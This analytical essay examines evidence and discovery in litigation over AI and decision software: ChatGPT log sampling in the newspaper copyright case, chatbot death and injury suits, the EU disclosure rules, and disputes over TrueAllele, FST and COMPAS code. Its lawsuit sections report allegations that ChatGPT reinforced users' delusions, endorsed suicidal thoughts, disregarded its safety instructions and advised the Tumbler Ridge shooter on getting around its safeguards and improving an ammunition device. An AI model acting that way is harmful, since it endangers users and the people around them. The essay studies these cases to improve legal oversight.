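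The figure of 24 counts verbatim copies, so it also leaves out summaries and close paraphrases and cannot settle the dispute over them. OpenAI argues that summaries and paraphrases mostly repeat facts, which nobody owns, while the publishers say that they replace a visit to the news site.

Still, experts for opposing sides arrived at nearly the same number, which is good evidence that long word-for-word copies are rare in the conversations they searched. Their agreement is weaker evidence about conversations not in the sample or text that neither side could see.

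### What 24 in 20 million implies

Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations is 1.2 per million. If the sample is random and the search found every copy, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.8 to 1.8 per million.

- Someone who read 10,000 random conversations would have only about a 1% chance of seeing a copy. They would have to read about 2.5 million for a 95% chance.
- Ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copies, with an interval of roughly 8,000 to 18,000. OpenAI retains tens of billions.
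- Over two years, a sample of 20 million contains an average of one copy per month. This is too few to show whether copying increased or decreased, unless the change was very large.

The last point supports the original request for 120 million conversations. That sample would have contained about 144 copies, or six per month, and narrowed the interval for the overall rate to about 1.0 to 1.4 per million, but it would have exposed another 100 million conversations. The added precision hardly seems worth the loss of privacy for estimating the overall rate alone, though it might have been for measuring the effect of OpenAI's filter.

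OpenAI can accurately describe the result as one copy in about 830,000 conversations, and the publishers can accurately describe it as thousands of copies. The rate is more relevant to whether ChatGPT replaces newspapers in general, while the total is more relevant to how many infringements there may have been.

Both descriptions assume that the search found nearly every copy. OpenAI did not say in its brief whether its expert searched the original or the redacted text. If masking hid half of the copies, the sample would contain 48, or 2.4 per million, which is twice the rate found but still very low.

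### Deleted, compressed and replaced conversations

A random sample only represents the collection it came from. The news organisations say that OpenAI damaged both the collection and the sample, and in July 2026 they asked the court to sanction it. The court has decided much less than they allege:

| Subject | What the court has ordered, found or said | What the news organisations allege | What OpenAI has said |
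|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to keep all logs it would otherwise delete. In February 2026 she called compliance an "ongoing issue". | OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and continued after the order. | Users own their conversations and should be able to delete them. |
| Compression | No finding | On at least 24 occasions, OpenAI compressed logs so that nobody could search them, tens of billions in all. | It had no system for searching large sets of logs, and building one would be very costly. |
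| Replacement | No finding | OpenAI replaced about 10% of the sample with other conversations. | A "processing error" affected 731,402 of them. |
| Testimony | Wang found that OpenAI's witness was not adequately prepared and that its lawyer's objections impeded the questioning. | OpenAI was hiding searches it had already run. | Preparation need only be reasonable and in good faith. |

The finding about testimony is the firmest of these. Wang noted in her *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition* (2026) that Vincent Monaco had prepared for two to five hours and had spoken only to lawyers. OpenAI's counsel objected more than 200 times. Wang said that any sanctions could include treating certain answers as admissions by OpenAI.

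OpenAI retrieved the 20 million conversations from compressed storage, so the obstacle to producing compressed logs is cost, as it was with the backup tapes in Zubulake. Deleted logs can no longer be produced. The news organisations allege that these include nearly all records from the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, and billions of conversations that users had deleted or marked as temporary. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports that they also allege OpenAI destroyed about a third of all conversation data in the month after The Times sued.

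They argue that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are especially likely to delete the conversation afterwards. This is plausible and could matter a lot. Suppose there are 10 billion surviving conversations with 1.2 copies per million, and 1 billion deleted ones with 12 per million. Each group would contain 12,000 copies, so even a perfectly random sample of the surviving conversations would miss the half that were in deleted ones.

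In 2025, the court tried to test whether deletions had removed useful evidence. Its order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* required two samples of 5 million rows each, one drawn from all conversation data and the other excluding temporary conversations and those that users had deleted. If the publishers' content was much more common in the first sample, the deletions had probably removed useful evidence.

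This was a sensible design, but the samples were too small to compare how often verbatim copying occurred. If each row is a conversation, the second sample would contain about six copies. If a tenth of the first sample were temporary or deleted conversations, and these were five times as likely to contain a copy, the first sample would contain about eight. Nobody could distinguish that difference from chance. The test could still have worked for something more common, such as any mention of a publisher. The results are blacked out in the public version of the sanctions motion.

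The replaced conversations are a smaller problem for the count of 24. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI replaced over a million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of the processing error. Those figures add up to about 8.7% of the sample, less than the 10% the plaintiffs claim elsewhere in the same filing. Even if the missing conversations contained copies at ten times the normal rate, the original sample would have had about 43 copies instead of 24.

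Replacement may have done more harm to the part of the case about conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages while answering. The news organisations say it left too few of these conversations. In them, the text of an article can be part of the model's input, so the model can copy it without having memorised it in training. OpenAI says its model limits how many words from a single source can appear in such an answer. The 20 million conversations are the main evidence for checking that claim.

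The news organisations want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying. The first request fits the alleged misconduct better. If OpenAI's deletions biased the sample, the rate of copying measured from it is unreliable, but the true rate is not necessarily high. The second request would have the court assume something that the news organisations' own experts did not find in the surviving conversations, though courts can impose such a penalty when a party destroys evidence on purpose.

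OpenAI opposes the motion, and the court has not yet ruled. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers asked for judgment on copying in chatbot answers against Microsoft only, because they consider the issue premature against OpenAI until the court decides on sanctions.

### Random samples and search hits

A random sample is good for estimating how often something happens, but finding particular examples takes a search. The experts in this case searched a random sample, so their result depends on the quality of both. Readers can learn a fair amount from it about the rate of verbatim copying, but very little about which articles ChatGPT copied. If ten billion conversations contain 12,000 copies, a sample of 20 million will include about 24 of them, or 0.2%. To find the others, a publisher would need a search of the whole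 collection.

Examples can be just as misleading without a sample of real conversations. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts sent its models more than 250 million prompts designed to force them to repeat articles, and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works they tested. In one study, OpenAI's expert asked the models about 710 random articles and got no copies in over 68,000 answers. The publishers' experiment shows that the models can repeat some articles, and OpenAI's suggests that they rarely do so in response to ordinary questions. Neither can show how often real users received a copy, because that depends on what users ask.

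Early in the case, the news organisations proposed that OpenAI search each month's logs for their articles before deleting or compressing them. OpenAI replied that it did not have the technology, but it keeps recent logs in searchable tables for 30 days, so the search might have been feasible. In May 2025 Monaco declared that OpenAI would need to design a custom system for n-gram searches, yet within six months OpenAI was offering them for the 20 million conversations. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because ten billion conversations are 500 times as many as 20 million. But the news organisations allege that OpenAI had already built tools that could search tens of millions.

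A monthly search would also have protected users' privacy much better. For the other side's lawyers to find the 24 conversations with verbatim copies, OpenAI had to give them access to 19,999,976 others. With a monthly search, the lawyers would have needed only the conversations that matched an article and, to calculate a rate, the total number searched.

They would still have needed to measure recall, and a random sample of the discards would not have worked for something this rare. They could instead have adapted the hidden-passage test suggested above for the training data. The publishers' staff could have created a few hundred conversations containing exact and slightly altered passages from their articles, without telling OpenAI which accounts they used, and counted how many the next monthly search returned.

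## Chat records in lawsuits over deaths and injuries

A sample of 20 million conversations would be almost useless to parents whose child died after months of talking to ChatGPT, because it would probably include few or none of the child's conversations. The parents need every conversation from that one account, in order, which is far less data. If the child and the chatbot exchanged 3,000 messages averaging 300 words, one lawyer could read all 900,000 words in about 60 hours.

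Lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots are becoming common. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. In October Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more cases, which it expects to join the twelve. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, and the others concern two people recovering from what their lawyers call AI-induced psychosis. All these plaintiffs need much the same records, so a court could set one format for all the cases.

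### The Tumbler Ridge records

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Six of the dead were children. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 because of worrying activity, but it did not tell the police, and she opened a second account.

In April, Sagan (2026) reported in *Tumbler Ridge victims’ families sue OpenAI* that the families of seven victims had sued OpenAI for negligence in a federal court in California. British Columbia's government filed its own suit there in September, alleging that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police about the shooter's account and that the company's leaders refused. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the government had asked OpenAI for the chat history without success.

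Turning down an informal request is defensible, because a company should not give a user's private conversations to every government that asks. But OpenAI is also resisting a formal order from the province's privacy commissioner, who told it in September to produce information about its policies and practices and the chatbot's interactions with Van Rootselaar. Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

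OpenAI wants the lawsuits to move to British Columbia, partly because many of the witnesses and records are there. This is a fair point about police, school and medical records. The province's attorney general replied that OpenAI was in the United States when it decided not to report the account. The records of that decision are presumably there too.

In the most recent ruling, on 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused a request by OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, to seal all the chat logs, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Sealing prevents the public from reading documents filed in court, though the opposing lawyers usually still can. Corley found that OpenAI and Altman had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's usual access to court records.

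She considered a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already made many of the exchanges public. Mother Jones magazine reported in two articles that autumn that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards and improve an ammunition device she had made. The second article relied on unnamed sources. Readers cannot check what came before and after a few leaked passages, which is a good argument for releasing the rest.

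OpenAI gave three other reasons for sealing the logs, including British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing police investigation. Corley dismissed the reference to the privacy law as vague. The police had not asked for sealing, and the province opposed it.

The remaining argument relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law that generally prohibits companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from disclosing their contents. The Act has no general exception for civil lawsuits, so if it covered ChatGPT, it could obstruct both discovery and public release in many other cases. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because ChatGPT users exchange messages with OpenAI's own system, whereas an email company carries messages between other people. But the Act also protects some data that companies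 store or process for customers, and OpenAI may argue the point more fully in another case.

Corley allowed only the narrow redactions the plaintiffs had requested, which cover conversations with "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. The two sides have 14 days to meet about a proposal for keeping those conversations sealed. The rest of the logs are due to become public on 8 December.

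### Families with and without the full history

Zane Shamblin's family had his ChatGPT conversations when they sued OpenAI over his suicide at age 23. Their complaint quotes directly from months of these conversations (McGuireWoods, *Product Liability & Mass Tort Monitor*, 2025), so the family could make specific allegations about what ChatGPT wrote to him.

The estate of Suzanne Adams had much less. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself in Connecticut, and some of his chats were publicly available. According to the estate's lawsuit, ChatGPT agreed in those chats that a printer in his home was a surveillance device and that his mother was monitoring him. But Fortune (2025) reported that the public chats contain no specific discussion of killing her or himself, and that OpenAI had declined to give the estate the full history. The estate could allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions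 about his mother, but it could not say what ChatGPT wrote, if anything, about violence. The missing conversations might support the estate's case, or they might show that ChatGPT urged him to get help.

Relatives of a dead user may have the user's phone or password. A user's victims have neither, so they depend on the company, a court or a leak to see the chats. Adams's estate and the families in Tumbler Ridge were both in this position.

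Opposing sides in a lawsuit can describe the same conversations very differently, even when both have the records. The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, is also suing OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI claimed in its defence that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

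The number of times a chatbot referred a user to a crisis line is hard to interpret without the order and timing of the referrals. Suppose it made 100 referrals in six months. If 95 came in the first two months and none came in the last week, the safeguards may have weakened as the danger grew. If 60 came in the last week, the company has a much better defence. A complaint that quotes only the chatbot's worst 20 answers has a similar weakness. Because each side can choose which parts of the record to present, a court needs the whole sequence.

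### What the conversation leaves out

The Raine family also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, as Fortune (2025) reported in August of that year. Nobody could establish this from the text of the chats. British Columbia's allegation about the reviewers has the same difficulty, because a user never sees a company's internal discussion of their account. A transcript usually lacks at least six things:

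| Missing record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which model wrote each answer, and whether a newer version behaved differently |
| System instructions | What the company had told the model to do, in text the user does not see |
| Stored memory | Which notes from earlier conversations the software added to the model's input |
| Safety-classifier scores | How dangerous a separate program rated each message, and what score would have triggered action |
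| Human review | Who read the conversations, how much they read and what they recommended |
| Account actions | Warnings, bans and new accounts, and when the company connected them to the same person |

Stored memory can change the meaning of an answer. If a user asks "Should I talk to her?", the model's answer may look harmless in the transcript. It looks worse if the software had also given the model a stored note that the user believes the woman is trying to kill him.

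The system instructions matter particularly to British Columbia's case because the province alleges that ChatGPT had a history of disregarding its safety instructions. To test this, the province's experts need the exact instructions in force on the day in question, since the company may have added others later.

### An incident file

The useful record to produce would be an incident file, which combines the conversations with these other records in a single timeline. In an invented case from 2027, Martin Voss becomes convinced that his neighbour, Ana Reyes, is poisoning his well. He attacks her, and she sues the company that made his chatbot.

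| Time | Event | Linked records |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February, 22:40 | The software saves a memory: "Neighbour Ana is poisoning the well" | Account A, memory 17 |
| 3 March, 23:05 | Voss asks about testing his water, and the answer treats the poisoning as fact | Message A-412; model 5.0; instructions version 88; memory 17 in use |
| 19 March, 01:12 | Voss writes that he will "make her stop" | Message A-655; violence score 0.91; review threshold 0.80 |
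| 19 March, 10:30 | A reviewer reads messages A-640 to A-655 and recommends calling the police | Review ticket 3071 |
| 19 March, 16:45 | A manager declines because there is "no identifiable target" | Decision note on ticket 3071 |
| 20 March, 09:00 | The company closes account A | Account action 1 |
| 22 March, 18:20 | Voss opens account B on the same phone | Company links the accounts on 9 May |
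| 28 April, 06:00 | Model 5.1 replaces model 5.0 | Release record |
| 3 May, 23:50 | Voss describes confronting Reyes, and the answer encourages him | Message B-88; model 5.1; violence score 0.62; no review |
| 4 May, 07:30 | Voss attacks Reyes | Police report |
| 9 May, 14:00 | The company preserves both accounts | Messages B-41 to B-54 missing; Voss deleted them on 1 April |

With the conversations alone, Reyes would have had three of these eleven rows. With the full timeline, her lawyer can see that the manager found no identifiable target, although memory 17 contained Reyes's first name and described her as a neighbour. The reviewer had read only 16 messages, and perhaps neither the reviewer nor the manager could see the memory. The lawyer can also ask why the violence score was lower on the night before the attack, and whether it would have been higher if the company had already linked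 the two accounts.

Because the messages are numbered consecutively, she can tell from the jump from B-40 to B-55 that 14 are missing. In an unnumbered transcript, those two messages would appear one after the other with no visible gap.

The company could fairly object that a file about one person makes a warning look more distinctive than it was. A score of 0.91 does not necessarily mean a 91% chance of violence. If 10,000 accounts a week exceed the threshold and almost none of their owners hurt anyone, failing to call the police about Voss looks more understandable than if only ten accounts exceed it. The file should therefore state how many accounts crossed the threshold that month and how many the company referred to the police. These totals would not expose anyone else's conversations.

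An incident file should be cheap compared with the bulk production of logs. Engineers would have to match records from several systems by account number and time, but for only one or two accounts. The harder problem is that a company may not have kept the old instructions or scores. (A later section covers legal duties to keep logs.)

### The European rules on disclosure

Article 9 of the EU's directive on defective products could help someone like Reyes get this file, because it makes a defendant disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible. A police report and a few screenshots from Voss's phone might be enough to make her claim plausible. Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026.

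The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It considers the legitimate interests of everyone concerned, including third parties, and particularly the protection of confidential information and trade secrets. A developer would probably object that its system instructions and classifier thresholds are confidential or trade secrets. The court can restrict who sees them, so a trade secret does not automatically justify withholding evidence.

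Article 9 also lets courts require evidence in an understandable form. The directive's preamble adds that evidence includes documents the defendant must create by compiling or classifying what it already has. Although the preamble only guides courts and does not bind them, it makes it difficult for a company to refuse to produce an incident file merely because no such file exists yet. The American rule that allows production "as kept" helps claimants less.

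If a defendant fails to disclose evidence, the court presumes under Article 10 only that the product was defective. Reyes would still have to prove her injury and that the defect caused it. However, the court also presumes the causal link if a defect is established and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can benefit from a presumption of either or both.

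It is unclear whether handing over records in an unusable form counts as a failure to disclose. If a company sent Reyes all of Voss's messages in random order and without times, it would in a sense have disclosed the evidence. She could ask the court to order a better form and, if the company ignored that order, argue that it had failed to disclose. National courts will have to decide whether ignoring such an order triggers the presumption. If it does not, the power to order a particular form will be much weaker.

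Claimants must also disclose evidence that a defendant shows it needs to counter the claim. In a case like Raine's, this could mean medical records, since OpenAI argues that he had told ChatGPT about risk factors dating from years before he used it.

Developers may dispute whether the directive applies. It covers software, but its preamble excludes information, and a company could argue that a harmful answer is information. The claimant could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer, including its memory and safety filters. That seems the stronger argument when the filters failed. A substantial modification after 8 December 2026 can bring an older product under the new rules, so the model version in the incident file might determine which law applies.

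Claimants will also depend on how each country writes the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, claimants generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law consistently with the directive as far as they can.

### Privacy and dangerous content

People may tell a chatbot things they would never have told their family, and they can't object to publication after they die. Corley noted that no individual or body in British Columbia had come forward in more than a month to assert a privacy interest. This is weak evidence that nobody had one, because Van Rootselaar, her mother and her younger brother were dead. The stronger reason for releasing her chats is that the lawsuits are about what ChatGPT wrote to her.

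The plaintiffs asked Corley to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She refused for a similar reason, which was that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to a user who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. Redacting those exchanges would have hidden part of the alleged failure from the public.

The case for privacy is stronger when the user harmed nobody else. A teenager's parents may need the whole chat history to understand a suicide, but the public rarely needs all of it. Lawyers on both sides could have the complete history under a protective order, and the court could make public only the passages they rely on, with enough surrounding conversation to prevent misleading quotation.

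Friends, classmates and therapists who appear in the chats did not choose to be there. Replacing each name with a consistent code, such as "Friend 2", would protect them reasonably well and still let readers tell them apart. Chats involving people in a small town may need more care, since the remaining details can identify someone.

There is good reason to keep instructions for making weapons from the public, but the lawyers and their experts need to read them, because a court's view of whether the product is defective could be affected by whether ChatGPT gave vague encouragement or advice that works. The public version should mark each removal with its message numbers, time, length and category, such as "A-301 to A-306, 840 words, weapons advice". Readers could then see when the advice came, how much there was, and what the company did afterwards, without learning how to build a weapon.

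## Testing proprietary decision systems in court

Some decision systems give a court only a number, such as the strength of a DNA match or a defendant's risk of committing another crime. People who dispute the number need to know how the system produced it. The company that sells the system usually offers a description of the method and some validation studies, which test the system on cases with known answers.

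Whether a published method and a validation study are enough depends on what a party is trying to show. A published method lets a statistician judge whether the approach makes sense. A good validation study shows how often the system is right on cases like those in the study. Neither proves that the program follows the published method exactly, or that it works on a case unlike any the researchers tested.

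### Two rulings on TrueAllele

Court disputes over testing proprietary decision systems have most often involved TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixtures of DNA from several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if an unrelated person did. Its maker, Cybergenetics, keeps the 170,000 lines of source code secret.

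In 2012 prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with the 1977 murder of a 17-year-old. One laboratory found that his DNA matched a profile that about 1 in 10,000 African Americans would share. The TrueAllele software calculated that a match with Chubbs was 1.62 quintillion times more likely than a chance match with an unrelated Black person. Chubbs's lawyer wanted the source code to question the difference between the two figures. The trial judge ordered the prosecutors to produce it and excluded the TrueAllele results when they refused.

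The California Court of Appeal, in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), overturned the order. The court required a "particularized showing" that the code was relevant and necessary. Chubbs already had the manuals, patent documents, published articles and a report explaining the program's assumptions. His expert said that only the code would allow a full check, but never explained how he would use it. The court also thought the lawyer's evident understanding of the method undercut her argument.

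The criticism of the expert was fair, but the point about the lawyer was not. Understanding a method doesn't help anyone check whether a program follows it.

The code might not have explained the difference anyway. Slides by Cybergenetics (2022) list the results of nine methods on the Chubbs data, ranging from 10,000 to TrueAllele's 1.62 quintillion. Two versions of one program differ by a factor of about 1,700. All nine methods supported a match, and much of the variation probably came from their assumptions. Running several programs on the same data would have been a simple way to show a jury how much the number depended on the choice of program, although it could not have shown which number was right. No jury considered the question, because Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016.

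In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), six years after the Chubbs ruling, the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reached the opposite result. TrueAllele had linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. The court granted his expert access, under a protective order, to the program's source code, bug reports, change logs, and design and testing documents.

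The judges examined who had validated the program. Cybergenetics, police laboratories or both had conducted each of the 36 studies, and only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics and the prosecution's expert witness, was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. These ties don't make the studies wrong, but none of the studies tested whether the code implemented the method correctly. Upturn, a non-profit that filed a brief in the case, added that the version used on Pickett's evidence was newer than every study the prosecution cited.

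Pickett also made a better request than Chubbs. His expert, Nathaniel Adams, had already reviewed the code of two similar programs and wrote 24 pages on what he needed and how he would use it. The two courts disagreed about how much developers' studies prove, but they were also ruling on very different requests.

### What the FST code revealed

One of the programs Adams had reviewed was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. The city resisted disclosing the code until a federal judge ordered it to.

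DNA programs examine many positions on the genome, called loci, and combine the evidence from each. The review showed that FST dropped a locus from the calculation whenever the frequencies of certain genetic variants there added up to more than 0.97. Roughly, this happened where the variants were too common to reveal much about who had contributed DNA. FST did not notify its users, and the reviewers found no sign of the rule in the publications or validation materials they examined.

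Dropping a seemingly uninformative locus can strengthen the case against a suspect, because even weak evidence can point away from the suspect. Suppose three loci have likelihood ratios of 20, 15 and 0.4. Their product is 120. Without the third locus, it is 300, which makes the evidence that the suspect is a source look two and a half times as strong. According to the Appellate Division, FST's hidden rule caused it to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The developers may also have added the rule after a validation study, in which case the study tested a version of the program without it.

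Someone with permission to run FST could in principle have found the rule without reading any code, by gradually raising the frequencies and noticing a jump at 0.97. But nobody would have thought to try this without a hint. A change log could have provided one, so access to the log and the running program might have been nearly as useful as access to the code.

The court's other main example was weaker. Early in its opinion, the court said analysts had found errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, after the company had to reveal its code, but it later accepted that testing had detected the errors first. STRmix (2021) complained that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its program. In a later case, the State of New Jersey argued that the volume of "ground truth" testing, in which the testers know whose DNA is in each sample, was persuasive evidence that STRmix works.

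Tests like these measure how often a program is wrong, which is hard to estimate by reading the code. But they cover only the mixtures somebody thought to try, and FST had passed its own validation studies.

An expert would not need to read all of TrueAllele's code. Perlin estimated that doing so at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, Spearman's ruling on another request for the code in Washington State, describes how experts work in patent cases. One expert identifies the function in dispute, and a second then concentrates on the code for that function.

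The conditions of the inspection can matter more than the length of the code. Cybergenetics offered Pickett's expert a supervised visit under video surveillance, with an automatic fine of $1 million for any breach of the terms. The expert could take only handwritten notes and could read the code but not run it. An expert who finds a suspicious line needs to run the program with and without it to learn whether it affects the result. These terms were even more restrictive than those for OpenAI's secured room for training data, where visitors could run searches.

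### Disclosure refused in 21 of 24 disputes

Pickett's success was unusual. Cen and colleagues found 24 cases in which a defendant sought TrueAllele's source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. Cen and colleagues also compared the legal tests that courts use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. Under the Frye test, courts consider whether the relevant scientists generally accept a method. Under the Daubert test, they also consider whether anyone can test the method and how often it is wrong. Cen and colleagues conclude that the choice of test made little difference to disclosure, although Daubert might seem more favourable to it.

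Their numbers are too small to establish this. Courts applying Frye itself ordered disclosure in one case out of 13, and courts applying Daubert in one out of four. (The other seven cases used state variants.)

The 21 refusals also count for less than 21 independent rulings would, because later courts relied on earlier ones. In 2012 a Pennsylvania court accepted Perlin's assurance that validation studies were the best test of the code. It cited two studies without mentioning that he had helped write both. Other courts repeated its reasoning, creating what the New Jersey judges called a "house of cards". The three courts that ordered disclosure were among the more recent, and in each case the defence could point to errors reviewers had found in similar software.

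### When the code is not the missing record

For some systems, the source code would not answer the most important question. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court examined the use of COMPAS, a commercial program that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering several factors, including his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales. Loomis wanted to know how the program weighed his answers and which population it compared him with.

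The court decided that he had enough information because he could check the data about him that went into the program, see his scores and read the developer's public guide. It also relied on validation studies from other states, including New York, while acknowledging that nobody had completed one in Wisconsin. As Cen and colleagues describe, the court required future reports with COMPAS scores to include a written warning about the missing Wisconsin study and the program's secrecy.

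Suppose 60% of the people COMPAS rates as high risk in New York reoffend, but only 40% of those in Wisconsin. The code would be the same in both states, so reading it would not reveal this difference. Loomis needed a table of scores and later arrests for Wisconsin defendants, which would have exposed very little of the company's method. The warning was a poor substitute because a judge could not learn from it whether the scores were too high or too low, or by how much.

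Code can also be insufficient without other people's data. In Houston, teachers challenged a program that scored them on their students' test results. Their expert got access to much of the code but still couldn't reproduce a single teacher's score, because each score depended on all the other teachers' data. The judge concluded that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy rather than force disclosure of the trade secrets. The school district later agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify. Overturning the policy is an attractive solution when a public body can manage without the system.

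*Mehrara v. Canada* (2024) concerned Chinook, a spreadsheet program that displayed visa applicants' details to immigration officers. The government deleted the spreadsheets every day. It said Chinook organised information that officers already had elsewhere, and the court accepted this without seeing how Chinook had presented the application. The court remarked that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", but ordered no change.

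Chinook's layout could have affected decisions, because officers might see only a shortened version of an applicant's evidence and the tool offered them ready-made reasons for refusal. A lawyer in the case argued in later litigation that this could weaken applicants' rights. An officer who doubts an applicant's honesty has to contact the applicant, but one who finds the evidence insufficient can refuse without doing so. If the ready-made reasons favour insufficiency, fewer applicants will get a chance to respond.

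The government could have kept a dated copy of the spreadsheet's layout and the data for each row, which would have taken up little space. Counts of each refusal reason before and after Chinook's introduction would have tested the lawyer's argument better than any single spreadsheet.

### A circular problem and a test for judges

Chubbs had to explain what the code would reveal without having seen it. This "Catch-22" is central to what Cen and colleagues call the privatization of proof. Pickett could point to FST only because a different court had already ordered disclosure of FST's code.

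Cen and colleagues offer their three-step test, described earlier, as a way out. In their example of the publisher whose paywalled articles a language model has reproduced, it works like this:

1. **Need.** The publisher can't yet rebut the developer's argument that the model was only predicting ordinary journalistic language, but it could with access to the developer's records. The request passes.
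2. **Benefit and risk.** The baseline, the least access that would reproduce the elements of the claim, is permission to query all the relevant models. The request passes if:

   requested benefit ÷ requested risk ≥ baseline benefit ÷ baseline risk

Cen and colleagues think a search of the training data could pass, but that a full copy of the data or the model would probably fail. Instead of offering equivalent access, the developer may accept an adverse inference, which means the court assumes the withheld evidence would have hurt the developer's case.

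Benefit and risk seem impossible to put in common units, but the second step does not require it. The inequality can be rearranged as:

requested benefit ÷ baseline benefit ≥ requested risk ÷ baseline risk

The test now compares the usefulness of the requested access with that of the baseline, and does the same for risk. If searching the training data is three times as useful as querying the models, the request passes as long as it is no more than three times as risky. A developer gains by exaggerating risk only if it exaggerates the risk of the requested access more than that of the baseline, because exaggerating both tenfold, for example, cancels out.

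Somebody still has to estimate these multiples. The developer knows most about its own risk, which Cen and colleagues define as the size of a possible loss combined with its likelihood. Their measure of benefit, the cost of getting equivalent access independently, works badly for a case like FST, because a defendant could spend millions building a program from FST's published method and still not reproduce the hidden rule. A neutral court-appointed expert could probably make better estimates than either side, but would still have to guess what the records contain.

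The choice of baseline largely determines the result, and it can produce strange outcomes. If the public can already query a model, letting the publisher query it adds almost no risk. Suppose the benefit is 10 and the risk is 0.1, for a ratio of 100. A search of the training data with a benefit of 100 and a risk of 2 has a ratio of only 50, so it fails against that baseline even though it is ten times as useful and the risk is still small. Cen and colleagues expect such a search to do better than this, but the formula does not guarantee it.

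The DNA cases have a similar problem. If Chubbs needed only to evaluate TrueAllele's method, the baseline is published articles, which carry no risk, and a request for the code is almost certain to fail. If he needed to check that the program followed the method, the baseline may be the code, and the request passes automatically because the two ratios are equal. The judge would decide the dispute by choosing what Chubbs needed to check, before estimating any benefit or risk. The test is still useful if it makes judges state that choice openly.

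The first step also brings back part of the circular problem, since the judge has to predict whether records the requesting party hasn't seen could prove its claim. A small first disclosure would help more than a formula. In Zubulake, the judge ordered a sample of five backup tapes before deciding about the rest. For a program like TrueAllele, the first disclosure could be the change log and the bug reports, which would show whether the developer had changed the calculation since the last validation study. An expert could then ask for specific parts of the code.

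### The models a developer discards

Even complete access to a model may not reveal how the developer chose it. Many models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people, so a developer could train thousands and pick one that gives the answer it wants. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of selection could change the answers.

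The study trained roughly 2,400 to 2,800 models on each of four public datasets, varying the data cleaning, model type, settings and random starting point. It used an ordinary, smaller search to find a reference model. It then kept every model whose prediction error was no more than 1% worse than the reference model's, and counted the people for whom at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision.

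| What the models predict | People tested | Models within 1% | People with a reversible decision | After further checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of home-equity credit | 1,899 | 56 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Rearrest within two years | 563 | 275 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Income above $50,000 | 9,761 | 90 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Good or bad credit risk (Germany) | 200 | 26 | 48.5% | 35.0% |

The last column adds checks on other measures of accuracy and, where the data allowed, on differences between groups. These checks reduced the problem but did not remove it. The percentages do not mean that a single model could reverse all of these decisions, since different people may need different models. Still, a company in a dispute with one customer needs only one. (The rearrest data are the well-known COMPAS records from Florida, but the researchers trained their own models on them and did not test the commercial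 program.)

The same method worked on an estimate that might appear in a climate lawsuit. The reference model attributed 32% of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California to climate change. Other models within 1% of its accuracy gave figures from −11% to 48%, so a defendant's expert could choose one in which climate change appeared to make such fires less likely.

A developer can also edit a finished model directly. A flexible model has enough adjustable numbers that the developer can change one person's prediction and cancel out the effects on everyone else in the scored data. Chou and colleagues did this within the 1% limit for all but one of the people they targeted.

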